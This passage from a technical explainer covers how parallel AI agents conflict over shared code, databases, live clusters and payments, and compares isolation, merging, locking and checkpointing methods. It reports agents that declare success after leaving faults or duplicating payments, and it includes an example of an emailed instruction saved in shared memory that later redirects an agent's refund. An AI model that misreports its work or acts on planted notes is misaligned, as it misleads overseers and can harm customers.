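| Git worktrees | Working files, index and current branch | Project history, databases, network services |
| Containers | Files, installed software and running programs | The core of the operating system, and any service they can reach |
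| Virtual machines | The whole operating system | The physical machine, and any service they can reach |
| Database branches and staging copies | Stored data and its structure | Files and outside services |

A git worktree is an extra working directory attached to the same project, with its own index and usually its own branch (a separate line of commits). It would have prevented Rajiv's mixed commit. But worktrees share the project's history, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), worktrees in Anthropic's coding product also share its plugins. If a user permanently approves a command for an agent in one worktree, that approval generally applies in all the others, so approving a command for C could also approve it for D.

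Many people separate agents mainly by giving them different tasks. Of the 14 users in *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 divided code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's outputs. Two kept agents in entirely separate projects, and one accepted the overlap and dealt with conflicts later.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether instructions alone can keep agents from interfering with each other's work. In their system, CAID, a manager agent gives tasks to two or four engineer agents. In one version, each engineer had its own worktree. In the other, all the engineers shared one workspace, and the manager assigned them different files and warned them against interfering. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

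| Benchmark | One agent | Shared workspace with instructions | Separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Instructions worked better on Commit0-Lite than on PaperBench. On Commit0-Lite, the manager can use the file structure to divide the work. On PaperBench, the manager has to work out a structure from the research paper, and agents in a shared workspace did worse than one agent. Separate worktrees gave the best scores on both, but they took longer than one agent and cost about twice as much on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite.

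### One database behind two worktrees

C's and D's worktrees each contain a copy of the project's settings file, and both copies give the address of the same test database. This can cause trouble even if the agents never edit the same file:

1. C runs a script that renames a database column from "amount" to "amount_eur".
2. D runs its tests. They fail because D's code still asks for "amount", although none of D's files have changed.
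3. D concludes that the column has the wrong name and changes it back.
4. C's tests, which passed a minute ago, now fail.

Git reports no conflict because the database isn't part of the project's files.

Scripts like C's are called migrations, and developers usually number them. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two Claude Code instances in different worktrees that both created migration 267, presumably because each had found 266 to be the latest. The scripts made different changes to the database but had the same filename, so the second silently replaced the first.

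The shop can prevent the dispute over the column by giving C and D their own database branches. A database branch starts with the original's data and stores only later differences, so it's usually quick to create. A full staging copy also works, but takes longer to make and may contain customers' personal data. Each agent also needs a credential that opens only its own copy. Otherwise, an agent could still connect to the shared database if an old settings file contains its address.

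A and B can't have separate ledgers in the same way, because the shop needs a single record of whether it has refunded order 4417. Even on separate virtual machines, the agents could still have paid twice if both could write to that ledger. The shop therefore has to control access to the ledger rather than copy it.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, make the same point about live databases and clusters (groups of machines that run a company's services). They also show that agents can interfere with each other without writing to the same thing. In their test, one agent repaired services that used a faulty software image while another created a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the image's name before the repair and used it for the copy. The first had listed the services before the copy existed, so its repair missed the copy. Both agents reported success,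 but the copy had the faulty image. Like the double refund, this result isn't serializable.

### Fork and merge

Where the shop can copy state, its agents can work on separate copies and combine the results. With git, this works as follows.

1. C and D each get a branch and a worktree. Both branches start from the same commit on the main branch, called the base.
2. Each agent edits its own files, runs its tests and commits the result.
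3. C finishes first. The main branch hasn't changed since the base, so C's version becomes the new main version.
4. When D finishes, git makes a three-way merge. It compares the base with the main version and the base with D's version. If only one of them changed a passage, git keeps that change. If both changed the same lines differently, git reports a conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the code should be.
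5. Someone tests the combined version before it becomes the new main version.

The fifth step matters because a merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program. Suppose the base contains this function in `refunds.py`:

```python
def refund_total(order):
    return order.paid - order.refunded
```

C renames the function `refund_due` and updates every call to it in the base. Meanwhile, D adds a new file, `notices.py`, which uses the old name:

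```python
from refunds import refund_total

def notice(order):
    return f"We will refund {refund_total(order)} euros."
```

Both agents' tests pass because C's workspace has no file that uses the old name and D's still has the old function. The changes also merge without conflicts because C and D changed different files. But when the combined program loads `notices.py`, Python stops with an error because `refund_total` no longer exists.

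*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) divides conflicts into three layers. In a textual conflict, git can't combine the edits. In a build conflict, git combines them, but the program fails to compile or to pass automatic code checks. In a semantic conflict, the program builds, but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions. The renamed function would be a build conflict in a compiled language. Python doesn't check for this kind of error in advance by default, so it may not appear until someone runs the program.

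A semantic conflict can be harder to find. Suppose C keeps the old name but makes the function return cents instead of euros. The combined program would run normally but show 8,000 euros to a customer who is owed 80. D's tests could catch this, but only if someone runs them on the combined program. The *Claude Code* handbook recommends testing each branch before the merge and the whole program afterwards.

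These checks are needed even when two agents have changed different files, because Git can still report a conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) examined 715 pairs of changes that coding agents had proposed at overlapping times. Git reported textual conflicts in 167 pairs, and in 79 of those the agents hadn't edited any of the same files. This happens because agents often start from different versions of the main branch. Git compares their branches with the last commit the two have in common, so the branch that started later also brings in other people's changes. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs with both changes starting from that common commit, and all 48 merged cleanly.

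The sample deliberately included many pairs from different coding products, so these proportions don't show how common such conflicts are in general. A trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, so the shop can test every pair instead of guessing from lists of files. Trial merges won't reveal duplicated work, though. Among 6,945 pairs of proposals with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no edited file in common.

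### Who should merge

If every agent merges its own work, C and D may both test against the same old main version and then merge one after the other, leaving the combination untested. The shop would need a rule that each agent fetches the latest main version and repeats its tests before merging. With one designated merger, changes enter one at a time and the merger can test each combination. But the agents may have to wait, and the merger may not understand why the author wrote the code that way. *CoAgent* argues that a model reviewing merged code usually can't reconstruct the author's intent.

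In CAID, the manager attempts each merge. If there is a conflict, the engineer that submitted the change has to fetch the main version, resolve the conflict and submit again.

The most direct evidence on working in separate copies comes from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 12 open-source projects. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same code. The agents work in separate containers and can exchange messages, but neither can see the other's files. The researchers' software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The task counts as a success only if all the tests pass. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks even the reference solutions for the two features conflict with each other.

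Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Letting the agents message each other reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% of the others. Agents that agreed on who would edit which lines could still fail, as in one run where they never discussed the parameter values their code should use. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

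The project repeated the comparison using GPT-5.5 in a May report that hasn't been peer-reviewed. CooperBench (2026) added teams in which one agent, the lead, combined both agents' work. Du and colleagues later used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare a single agent with a pair of peer agents on 47 of the tasks.

| Models | One agent | Two peers | Two agents, lead merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | 25% | Not tested |
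| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | Not tested |

The lead's advantage over two peers is partly due to the scoring. In the May tests, 56% of the peer pairs had a merge conflict, and the software then kept only the first agent's changes, so the second feature was missing. Peers with a proper procedure for resolving conflicts might do much better. In another 32% of pairs, the agents copied each other's work until only one feature was left, then submitted identical changes. Using a lead also had drawbacks. The lead typically kept working for about two minutes after the other agent had finished, and in 87% of the full team's failures, the combined code was too broken for the tests to run.

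Du and colleagues judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be broken and excluded them. On the remaining 469, the released results rise to 59.1% for peers and 74.4% for teams with a lead, so the order stays the same. Their system, Relic, scored 79.1% without a permanent lead. On the 47 tasks where all the agents ran the same model, Relic solved 28 and a single agent solved 26, a difference too small to show an advantage.

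The same paper has a more useful result from a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6. Teams fully met 22.2% of groups of related requirements when software enforced the rules they had adopted, but 15.0% when the agents only had the rules in writing. This agrees with Geng and Neubig's finding that separate worktrees work better than instructions to keep apart.

For closely linked features, it may be better for agents to take turns than to work in parallel and merge the results. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) had each agent start from the previous agent's finished code. Across 28 pairs of features, agents taking turns never broke a feature that a single agent could complete, whereas agents working in parallel did so in seven pairs. The experiment was small, but the result makes sense because the second agent can read the first agent's code instead of guessing what it will be.

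If C and D do work in parallel, a single component should merge their changes. This could be a short program rather than a model. It would attempt each merge, run the tests and return any failure to the agent responsible.

### Data that merges automatically

Some data needs no merger. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a way of storing data so that separate copies always combine without conflict. Meiklejohn, who worked on such systems for years, credits Marc Shapiro and colleagues with the foundational work. If $x \sqcup y$ is the result of merging copies $x$ and $y$, one common kind of CRDT requires that

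$$x \sqcup y = y \sqcup x, \qquad (x \sqcup y) \sqcup z = x \sqcup (y \sqcup z), \qquad x \sqcup x = x$$

If agents only add entries to a set, and merging two copies keeps every entry from either copy, the order of merging doesn't affect the result, and neither does merging the same copy twice.

Suppose the shop had stored its refunds in such a set. A adds refund $r_1$ and B adds refund $r_2$, both for 80 euros on order 4417. The merged set is

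$$\{(r_1, 80)\} \cup \{(r_2, 80)\} = \{(r_1, 80),\ (r_2, 80)\}$$

Unlike the original ledger, this set shows both refunds, but they add up to twice the price of the order. Each agent's copy contained only one refund of 80 euros, so it satisfied the rule that refunds must not exceed the price. The rule failed when the copies merged because it depends on the total of all the entries, and neither agent could see the other's.

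A CRDT guarantees that every copy ends up the same, but the result can still break the shop's rules. *CoAgent* argues more broadly that CRDTs handle only operations whose order doesn't matter, which excludes most business logic. CRDTs suit tags, notes and counts better than a limited sum of money. To enforce the limit, A and B would have to coordinate before either paid.

### Shared memory

Agents in separate containers may still share a memory, a store of notes that they carry from one task to the next. A store that several agents can write to works like a shared file, which is easy to overlook because people think of memory as part of an agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving such information than on governing or repairing it.

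They warn that an old note can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired, and that a malicious note can take effect long after the attacker has gone. Suppose a thief emails agent B to say that refunds for a certain customer should go to a new account. B pays nothing but saves the instruction as a note. A week later, agent A finds the note while handling that customer's complaint and tries to send a refund to the new account. A never received the email, and running the agents in separate containers didn't stop the instruction from reaching it.

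Banning shared notes would have a drawback too. In CooperBench's May tests, teams with a lead solved 31 of 50 tasks with a shared scratchpad and 15 of 46 without one. The shop could make notes private by default and require every shared note to list its author, its source and an expiry date. Ding and colleagues would also record which users and tasks a note applies to, and whether an agent may act on it or only treat it as evidence. For refunds, an agent could use a note to decide where to look, but the refund service should check the ledger and the original card before it pays. The shop also needs a way to find every note an agent has shared, because restoring B's workspace wouldn't remove B's notes from a common store.

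Other shared services can connect agents in the same way. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through a shared internal service. The shop should therefore test whether its agents are separate. It could have C write a harmless, clearly marked entry in each place on the inventory that C can reach, then check whether D can read or change it. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the settings, because one copied file could connect C and D to the same database again.

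## Controlling changes to the state that agents share

Agents that share a ledger or a live system need rules for changing it. Lyu and colleagues compared several sets of rules using their case of the trial copy with the faulty software image.

### The canary case

Both agents worked on a live cluster that used Kubernetes, which starts each service from a packaged program called an image. Three services (geo, profile and reservation) had the wrong image. A repair agent had to find and fix every affected service. Meanwhile, a canary agent had to copy geo, with whatever image it used, to create geo-canary for a canary release. In a canary release, the copy later receives a small share of real traffic.

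| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | Repair agent lists the services | It finds three with the wrong image |
| 4.5 s | Canary agent reads geo's image | It gets the wrong image |
| 6.1 s | Canary agent creates geo-canary | The copy has the wrong image |
| 8.2 s | Repair agent restores the three images | geo-canary still has the wrong image |

Both agents reported success. The repair agent's closing check listed geo-canary, but the agent judged it outside the incident. No alarm went off because the canary wasn't running yet. The fault would have appeared only when real customers reached it.

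Both agents had outdated information by the end. After 6.1 seconds the repair agent's list was missing a service, and after 8.2 seconds the canary agent had an outdated image for geo. Language models make this more likely because they are slow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes while a simple tool call takes milliseconds, so other agents can change the same data several times between one agent's read and its next write.

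Reading the value again just before acting on it, an obvious precaution, wouldn't have helped the canary agent. At 6.1 seconds geo still had the wrong image, so a second read would have returned the same result.

### Looking for a serial order

If the repair agent had finished before the canary agent started, geo-canary would have copied the repaired image. If the canary agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four faulty services and fixed them all. Either order would have left geo-canary with the right image, so the actual result matches neither and isn't serializable.

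With more agents, trying every order takes too long. Database designers instead draw an arrow from one participant to another whenever the first must have come earlier:

- The canary agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so an arrow runs from the canary agent to the repair agent.
- The repair agent listed the services before the canary agent added one, so an arrow runs from the repair agent to the canary agent.

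The arrows form a loop, so no order satisfies both. A run without a loop is always serializable. A run with a loop might still produce a correct result by chance, but this one didn't.

Both arrows come from reads. The repair agent changed geo, profile and reservation, and the canary agent changed only geo-canary, so they never wrote to the same thing. Lyu and colleagues report that Claude Code's instructions for teams of agents call for working on separate sets of files, a standard these two agents already met. Merging separate copies wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because the changes don't overlap.

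Some database settings have the same gap. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction (a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit) works from a consistent picture of the data, and the database rejects it only if another transaction has changed the same items. Both agents would have passed that check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) likewise finds that a snapshot alone doesn't prevent agents from acting on stale data, and that the system must also check that the values they read haven't changed. A company that relies on its database for protection should check whether it has selected the "serializable" setting, since many databases use a weaker one by default.

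### How common these conflicts are

There are no good figures for how often agents conflict over shared state in systems in everyday use. Yang and colleagues attribute MAST's category of misalignment between agents, which they put at 36.9% of failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state. That probably overstates the share these problems cause, because the category also includes agents that withhold information or ignore what another agent told them. Khan, by contrast, argues that such taxonomies largely miss these conflicts because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state.

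In Khan's own tests, agents produced output from stale data in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the workload. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce those results, so the figures mainly show how much the rate depends on the task. In deer-flow, a real agent application from ByteDance, Khan also reproduced a lost update, in which one write silently replaces another.

### Locking

Two-phase locking prevents conflicts by making agents wait. An agent first collects locks and later releases them, hence the name.

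1. Before reading an item, the agent takes a shared lock. Other agents can still read the item but can't change it.
2. Before changing an item, the agent takes an exclusive lock. No other agent can read or change it.
3. The agent keeps all its locks until its task is complete, then releases them together.

When Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary case with locks, the result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other. Both agents began by reading widely and took many shared locks. The canary agent couldn't create geo-canary because the repair agent had locked the list of services, and the repair agent couldn't change geo because the canary agent had locked it for reading. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other, which is a deadlock. The software cancelled the canary agent's work, let the repair agent finish,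 then restarted the canary agent.

Cancelling work is also harder on a live system than in a database. The canary agent might already have changed the cluster, and releasing its locks doesn't reverse those changes.

Locks are much more useful when no model runs while they are in place. Suppose the shop's refund service, which is ordinary software, handles each request like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT paid - refunded - pending FROM orders
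  WHERE id = 4417 FOR UPDATE;
-- stop here if the result is below 80
UPDATE orders SET pending = pending + 80 WHERE id = 4417;
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the order's row until `COMMIT`. The lock lasts milliseconds, however long agents A and B spend reasoning. "Pending" is money that the service has set aside for refunds but not yet confirmed as paid. A's request sets aside 80 euros, and the service then contacts the payment company. When B's request arrives a moment later, nothing is left to refund, so the service refuses it. B may still believe that the refund is unpaid, but this doesn't matter because the service checks the ledger itself.

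### Checking versions at the end

Optimistic control lets agents work without locks and looks for conflicts afterwards.

1. The agent reads whatever it needs, and the software records the version of each item.
2. The agent's changes go into a private area that other agents can't see.
3. When the agent has finished, the software checks whether anyone has changed an item that the agent read.
4. If nobody has, the software publishes all the changes at once. Otherwise it discards them and the agent starts again.

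In the canary case, this was slower than locking, and the run took 63.7 seconds. The canary agent had begun by inspecting the whole cluster, so each of the three repairs changed something it had read. The software rejected the agent's work at the end, and the agent repeated about 32 seconds of work, although only one detail of the canary was wrong.

The agent also couldn't tell from the rejection what had changed. Yang and colleagues suggest explaining the rejection to the agent, for example by naming the file that changed and the agent that changed it. This should help the agent avoid the same conflict on its next attempt, if the model can use this information.

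A private area is easy to provide for files but not for a live cluster, because a change to a running service has to take effect before the agent can see whether it works.

### What retries cost

Wide reading makes optimistic control expensive even when each file rarely changes. Suppose an agent reads $n$ files at the start of a task that takes $T$ minutes, and other agents change each file at random, on average $w$ times a minute and independently of one another. The chance that nobody changes any of these files during the task is

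$$P = e^{-nwT}$$

With 200 files, 0.0005 writes per file per minute and a 10-minute task, $nwT$ is 1. The chance of no conflict is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, even though each file changes only about once every 33 hours. If every attempt has the same chance, the agent needs an average of $1/P$, or about 2.7, attempts.

| Files read | Length of task | Chance of no conflict | Average attempts | Average total time |
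|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 min | 90% | 1.1 | 11 min |
| 200 | 5 min | 61% | 1.6 | 8 min |
| 200 | 10 min | 37% | 2.7 | 27 min |
| 200 | 20 min | 14% | 7.4 | 148 min |

Doubling the length of the task from 10 to 20 minutes makes the total time more than five times as long. Splitting the 10-minute task into two independent 5-minute tasks would reduce the average total from 27 minutes to about 16, even if each half still read all 200 files. Stopping the agent as soon as one of its files changes, instead of letting it finish first, would also help. Under the same assumptions, the average would fall to

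$$\frac{e^{nwT} - 1}{nw} = \frac{e - 1}{0.1} \approx 17 \text{ minutes}$$

The estimate counts every change to a file as a conflict, although many changes don't affect the task. It also assumes that changes are independent, but they tend to come in bursts. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) advises allowing at least twice as many retries as the estimate gives.

Retries become a more serious problem when many agents write to the same item. In Khan's test with sixteen such agents, 85.6% of attempts to save a change met a conflict. If attempts are independent, an agent with five tries succeeds with probability $1 - 0.856^5$, or 54%. (The paper gives 47%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

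### Fixing the order and letting agents repair their work

Locking and optimistic control both treat an agent as a program that can't tell whether a conflict matters. CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues built, relies on the model to make that judgement. Its software sits between the agents and their tools and works as follows.

1. **Order.** Before the agents start, the software puts them in a fixed order. The final result should be the same as if they had run one at a time in that order.
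2. **Declared tools.** Every tool lists what it reads and writes. A tool that changes something must also come with an inverse action, prepared in advance, unless it is marked as irreversible.
3. **Reads.** An agent sees changes by agents earlier in the order but not by later ones. If the software has no suitable copy or recording of the old value, it temporarily undoes the later changes so that the agent can read it.
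4. **Writes.** Changes take effect immediately. If two arrive in the wrong order and the order affects the result, the software undoes the later agent's change and applies both in the right order.
5. **Notification.** When an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software tells the later agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.
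6. **Finish.** An agent can't complete its task while it has notifications to deal with.

The fixed order is necessary because, with notifications alone, agents can keep responding to each other's changes forever. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 8. One agent must set $x$ to half of $y$, and the other must set $y$ to half of $x$. If they work at the same time, they set both numbers to 4. Each is then notified that the other's number has changed and corrects its own to 2, then to 1, and so on. If the agent responsible for $x$ comes first in the order, it sets $x$ to 4 and is never notified of changes to $y$. The other agent is notified that $x$ is now 4, sets $y$ to 2, and stops.

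In the canary case, the repair agent came first, so missing geo-canary was no longer a mistake because the canary wouldn't have existed yet. When the repair agent changed geo 15.7 seconds into the run, the software notified the canary agent. The canary agent reread geo's image, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and replaced it. This took 6.4 seconds, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds.

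CoAgent can do little to speed up a refund, because a payment cannot be reliably reversed. It would delay the later agent's payment until every earlier agent had finished.

### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five from live computer operations. The original tasks didn't conflict, so the researchers wrote a second task to conflict with each one. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model. A trial counted as correct if its result matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The table gives speed and token use relative to running one agent after the other.

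| Method | Correct results | Speed | Tokens | Conflicts per trial | Canary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 50.2 s, correct |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 | Not checked | 31.8 s, wrong |
| Two-phase locking | Much better than 13% | 1.04 | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks | 53.1 s, correct |
| Optimistic control | Much better than 13% | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts | 63.7 s, correct |
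| CoAgent | About 5% below reference | 1.4 | 1.15 | Agents repair their own work | 32.8 s, correct |

CoAgent kept most of the speed of uncoordinated agents without most of their errors. However, every pair was designed to conflict, which is the worst case for locking and optimistic control. Khan's tests suggest less overhead on ordinary work. Locking in those tests used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a version-checking method added about 8% on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Lyu and colleagues also tested only two agents at a time, and they wrote both CoAgent and the versions of the other methods they compared it with.

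CoAgent guarantees a serializable result only if each agent would succeed working alone, every action goes through a tool whose effects are declared correctly, and each agent that receives a notification judges it correctly and makes the right repair.

The last assumption failed in five of the 100 CoAgent trials, when an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If it is 5% and errors are independent, a company with 20 such conflicts a day has a 64% chance of at least one misjudgement on any given day. Such a mistake may be as hard to notice as the original canary. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but they didn't test any on these tasks.

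Declaring every tool's effects also takes work. Many agents use a general command line, and software can't determine in advance what an arbitrary command will read or change. CoAgent therefore has a separate agent that builds tools when other agents request them, and that can inspect the system but not change it. That agent built 25 tools over 71 computer-operations tasks. The working agent completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. The benefit came mainly from tools that pointed the agent towards likely faults, so this result isn't evidence for the concurrency method. If a tool's declaration omitted one of its effects, there would be a gap in CoAgent's protection.

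### S-Bus and Token Coherence

Two other designs track what agents have read, but for different purposes. S-Bus, a server that stores shared text in separately numbered items, is meant to stop agents from saving work that relies on outdated information. Parakhin's Token Coherence is meant mainly to avoid sending agents text they already have.

S-Bus logs every item an agent fetches and its version, so the agent doesn't need to declare what it has read. When the agent saves a change, the server compares the log with the current versions. Suppose an agent reads version 3 of a database description and writes a migration script for it, but another agent has meanwhile saved version 4. The server rejects the script, and the agent has to read the new description and try again.

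The server can detect only what agents fetch from it. In Khan's main test, of the items agents referred to in a step, they had fetched only 26.1% during that step. They remembered most of the others from earlier steps. The log also keeps those earlier reads, and over a whole session it covered 99.8% of the items agents reported using. But agents exaggerated what they had used, so Khan estimates the real coverage at below 70%.

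Khan tested S-Bus by having groups of four agents plan data systems, with each agent writing its own part and reading the others'. None of the 638 changes saved with the check on relied on an outdated version, compared with 590 of the 639 saved with it off. Khan didn't measure whether those 590 changes made the plans worse. In a separate test with 600 trials, where each item also had only one writer, the results were equally coherent with and without the check.

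When several agents wrote to one shared text, the check increased the share of results containing contradictions from 85.6% to 100%. With the check, S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other, whereas some contributions disappeared without it.

S-Bus probably wouldn't have prevented the canary error. It checks each change when an agent saves it, and at 6.1 seconds geo's image hadn't changed yet. It also doesn't check whether new items have appeared in a list that an agent read earlier.

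Token Coherence adapts a method from computer processors, which keep private copies of data in fast memory and must detect when those copies become outdated. A central service records whether each agent's copy of a document is still valid. An agent must get sole permission to write before it changes the document. The service marks the other copies as invalid, and the other agents fetch the new version only when they next need it.

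| | S-Bus | Token Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Versions that each agent has fetched | Whether each agent's copy is still valid |
| What it aims to guarantee | No saved change relies on an outdated version of another item, as far as the server's log shows | One writer at a time, versions that never go backwards, and a limit on how long an agent uses an old copy |
| How the author tested it | Formal checks and tests with running agents | Formal checks with three agents and one document, and simulations |
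| Main result | 0 of 638 outdated changes, against 590 of 639 | 84% to 95% fewer tokens than resending every document at each step |

The evidence for S-Bus is stronger, but S-Bus isn't safer than an ordinary database. Khan compared it with PostgreSQL and Redis, two established data stores, and none of the three accepted an outdated change in tests that included 427,308 conflicts. Khan sees simplicity as its advantage, since agents can use it through ordinary web requests.

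The savings from Token Coherence come from simulations that ran no language model. The limit on old copies is also less certain than the paper's formal check suggests. The printed specification lets an agent read its copy any number of times without an update, which would break the limit, so the successful check seems to depend on a restriction missing from the specification. Even if the limit held, an agent could still use a slightly old copy and repeat a refund.

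Token Coherence can't change several documents together. An agent's permission to write also expires, by default after 30 seconds, so that a crashed agent can't block the others. Parakhin found that a slow model could take longer than that to produce a valid change, which the service then discarded.

### Which method suits which state

The choice depends mostly on how long a change takes, whether the software can keep it private, and how costly a repeat would be.

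| Shared state | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger lines, stock levels and bookings | A short lock inside ordinary software | The check and the change take milliseconds |
| Code and other files that are easy to copy | Separate copies, with version checks and tests before merging | Agents can work for a long time without blocking each other |
| Reference documents with one writer each | Version checks on everything the agent has read, using S-Bus or a database | Conflicts are uncommon, and only the affected agent has to retry |
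| Large documents that many agents read but few change | Token Coherence to reduce cost, with a version check before any important change | Most copies stay valid, but an old copy is not a safe basis for a decision |
| One text with several authors | Taking turns | Each author needs to read what the others have written |
| Live clusters and similar systems | One agent at a time, or a method like CoAgent if speed matters and most changes are reversible | There is no private copy to work on |
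| Payments and emails | A final check by ordinary software, one request at a time for each order or message | A later repair may be impossible |

Some shared state needs less protection than this. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents in a debate, which mostly work on their own arguments, can tolerate a weaker setting than agents that edit the same code.

CoAgent is promising for live systems, but it is a new research system with a known rate of misjudgement. If two maintenance tasks take a minute each, running them one after the other is less work than preparing an inverse for every tool. CoAgent makes more sense when tasks take hours and only occasionally affect each other.

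None of these methods protects against a writer that doesn't use it. If an employee edits the shop's ledger through a spreadsheet that ignores the "pending" column, the refund service can still approve a refund that the employee has already paid. The shop therefore has to remove direct write access to the ledger from both employees and agents, so that every change goes through the refund service.

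## Restarting an agent without repeating its actions

Locks and version checks stop two agents from colliding, but a single agent can still repeat its own work after a crash. Restarting a long task from the beginning is wasteful, so agent software usually saves checkpoints and resumes from one of them. Whether this is safe depends on what the checkpoint contains.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint may contain the agent's context, its progress through the task and the files it is working on, though few contain all three. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems and studied five in detail. The five were LangGraph and CrewAI, which are frameworks for building agents; Hermes, a general-purpose agent; Cline, a coding agent; and E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents to work in.

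| System | What it saves | When it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | By default, when a task is complete | Files and running programs |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive | Most of the conversation, running programs, files over 10 MB |
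| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs |
| E2B | Everything in the sandbox, including running programs | When the developer's code requests it | Anything outside the sandbox |

No checkpoint in the table includes external effects. A checkpoint of B also doesn't include what other agents have learned from B since.

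### A crash between paying and recording

Suppose B sends instructions to the payment company without going through the refund service, and a customer is owed 60 euros for order 5203.

1. B's software saves a checkpoint in which the refund is approved but unpaid.
2. B sends the instruction, and the company pays 60 euros.
3. B's machine crashes before the software can save the result.
4. The software restarts B from the checkpoint, where the refund is still unpaid.

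The checkpoint would be identical if the crash had come just before B sent anything. B can't tell from the checkpoint whether it sent anything, so either resending or not resending could be wrong.

| B's choice | If the first payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The customer receives 120 euros | The customer receives 60 euros |
| Skip | The customer receives 60 euros | The customer receives nothing |

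Recording the payment before making it doesn't help, because a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. These figures show how poorly the frameworks handle a failure at that moment, but not how often one occurs.

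B could ask the company whether it has already paid, but the first instruction might still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking can't rule out a duplicate unless there is a known limit on this delay. Suppose B always pays a missing refund within time $T$ of the failure, the company's records lag by $\lambda$, and the first instruction takes effect after a delay $\delta$. If

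$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then B finds no payment whenever it checks, so it pays again. The first instruction then takes effect as well.

Li also tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs because they checked first. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way.

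Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that assumed a two-minute limit got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that assumed a one-hour limit got the right result in only 84%.

The agents in these tests still remembered sending the first request. An agent restored from a checkpoint saved before that request won't remember it, so it may not check whether the request was already sent.

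### Letting the receiver recognise a repeat

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the sender attaches to a request so the receiver can recognise a repeat. For order 5203, it would work as follows.

1. B's software creates a key, such as "refund-5203-1", and saves it before paying.
2. It sends the key with the payment instruction.
3. If the company hasn't seen the key before, it makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
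4. If the same request arrives again with that key, the company returns the stored result without paying.

B can now keep sending the instruction with the same key until it gets an answer, without knowing whether the first one arrived. A delayed first instruction does no harm, because it carries the same key. The company should reject a known key that arrives with a different amount. The simulated billing service in Li's tests does this, following the rules of the payment company Stripe.

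When every simulated service accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of the runs where one was available. Their own reports were a poor safeguard against duplicates, because in the main experiment they reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

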